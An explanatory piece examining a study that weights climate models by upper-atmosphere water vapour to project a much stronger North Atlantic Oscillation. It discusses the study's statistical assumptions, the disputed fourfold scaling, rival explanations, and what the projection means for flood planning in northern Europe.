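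Researchers traced part of the disagreement between models to water vapour. When the planet gains energy, the upper atmosphere warms, and the amount of water vapour influences where it warms most. In CanESM5, moist air at the height of the jet extends to the jet's poleward side, and warming pushes the jet towards the pole, making the NAO more positive. In the French model, the moist air stops on the equatorward side, and the jet moves towards the equator. Across 16 models, the position of this moist air relative to the jet had a correlation of 0.62 with the jet's shift.

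Smith and his co-workers then used the observed position to weight the models. Models close to the observations got large weights, and models that moved the jet the wrong way got negative weights, which reversed their contribution. The unweighted mean of the models had shown almost no variation in the NAO and no correlation with the observed record. The weighted mean was highly correlated with the record, but its swings were too small, as in the signal-to-noise paradox, so the team multiplied them by about four.

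With this enlargement, the NAO rises to unprecedented levels by the end of the century if greenhouse gas emissions are very high. A University of Exeter news release warns of severe flooding and storm damage in northern Europe, and says cutting emissions could avoid the increase.

The study derives its weights from water vapour rather than the NAO record. This is a strength, because the weighted mean's match with the observed NAO was not guaranteed. But a century contains only about three separate 31-year periods, so a high correlation is weaker evidence than it looks.

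The projection also assumes that the link with water vapour holds in the real atmosphere. Across the 16 models, the correlation is 0.62, so water vapour accounts for about 38% of the differences between them. In a further test with 25 models and all outside influences, the correlation was 0.44, so water vapour accounted for about 19% of the differences. In the 2024 slides, the real atmosphere also lies outside the range of the 16 models, so the projection has to extend the straight line fitted to them beyond that range.

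According to the slides, the fitting method is ensemble regression, which Bracegirdle and Stephenson introduced in 2012. In a later paper with Sansom, they note that the method treats the real climate as exchangeable with the models and ignores errors common to all of them. This assumption is hard to reconcile with the study's premise that the models share a serious error. Multiplying by four corrects the size of the response, but the range of uncertainty would also need to be wider.

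The factor of four is doubtful for other reasons too. It comes from past variations, which eruptions and the sun helped to cause, whereas greenhouse gases dominate the projected rise. If the models underestimate the effect of eruptions fourfold but that of greenhouse gases only twofold, the projected rise is twice as large as it should be. Part of the factor may also reflect disagreement between models, whose differing responses partly cancel when averaged. Weisheimer and colleagues, including Smith, had already warned of this problem with pooled ensembles. The negative weights should reduce this cancellation but probably don't eliminate it. The factor would stay correct only if any remaining cancellation continued unchanged.

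Enlarging the forecast NAO doesn't correct every variable that depends on it, as Smith acknowledges in the slides. European temperature depends on both the winds and direct warming, and the models underestimate the winds' contribution. Multiplying the temperature forecast would enlarge both contributions and leave the balance between them wrong. Selecting model runs in which the NAO already has a realistic size avoids this problem. Smith and colleagues did this for rainfall in their 2020 decadal study.

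Other work supports the premise but not necessarily the size of the correction. Clement, Cane and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal-to-Noise Problem in Model Simulation of Decadal Climate Modes*, examined more than 50 models and found that the forced signal was too small in the NAO and in the main slow patterns of North Atlantic and North Pacific temperature. Marcet-Carbonell and colleagues found that summer trends were also too weak, and cite the 2025 NAO study as further evidence that models underestimate changes in the winds. They did not test the link with water vapour.

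The rival explanation, that models have too little internal variability, also has support. *Model spread in multidecadal NAO variability* (Bonnet et al., 2024) cites several studies in which models underestimate slow changes in the NAO. One proposed cause is that the simulated atmosphere reacts too weakly to the ocean. If too little variability is the main fault, some of the observed rise was natural, and multiplying the forced response by four would exaggerate future change.

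Researchers who trust the models can reach a conclusion opposite to that of the 2025 study. *New knowledge about changes in winter weather across Europe*, from the Norwegian research centre NERSC, reports that the NAO accounted for about a third of the variation in North Atlantic pressure a century ago and about half by the end of the twentieth century. The models showed no sign that climate change caused this increase, so the researchers suggested natural variability. That inference is only as reliable as the models' forced response, which is disputed.

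For planning flood defences in northern Europe, the enlarged projection is more useful as a storyline than as a central forecast. It describes a physically plausible rise in the NAO that the plain average of the models would have hidden, but there isn't yet enough evidence to assign that rise a probability.
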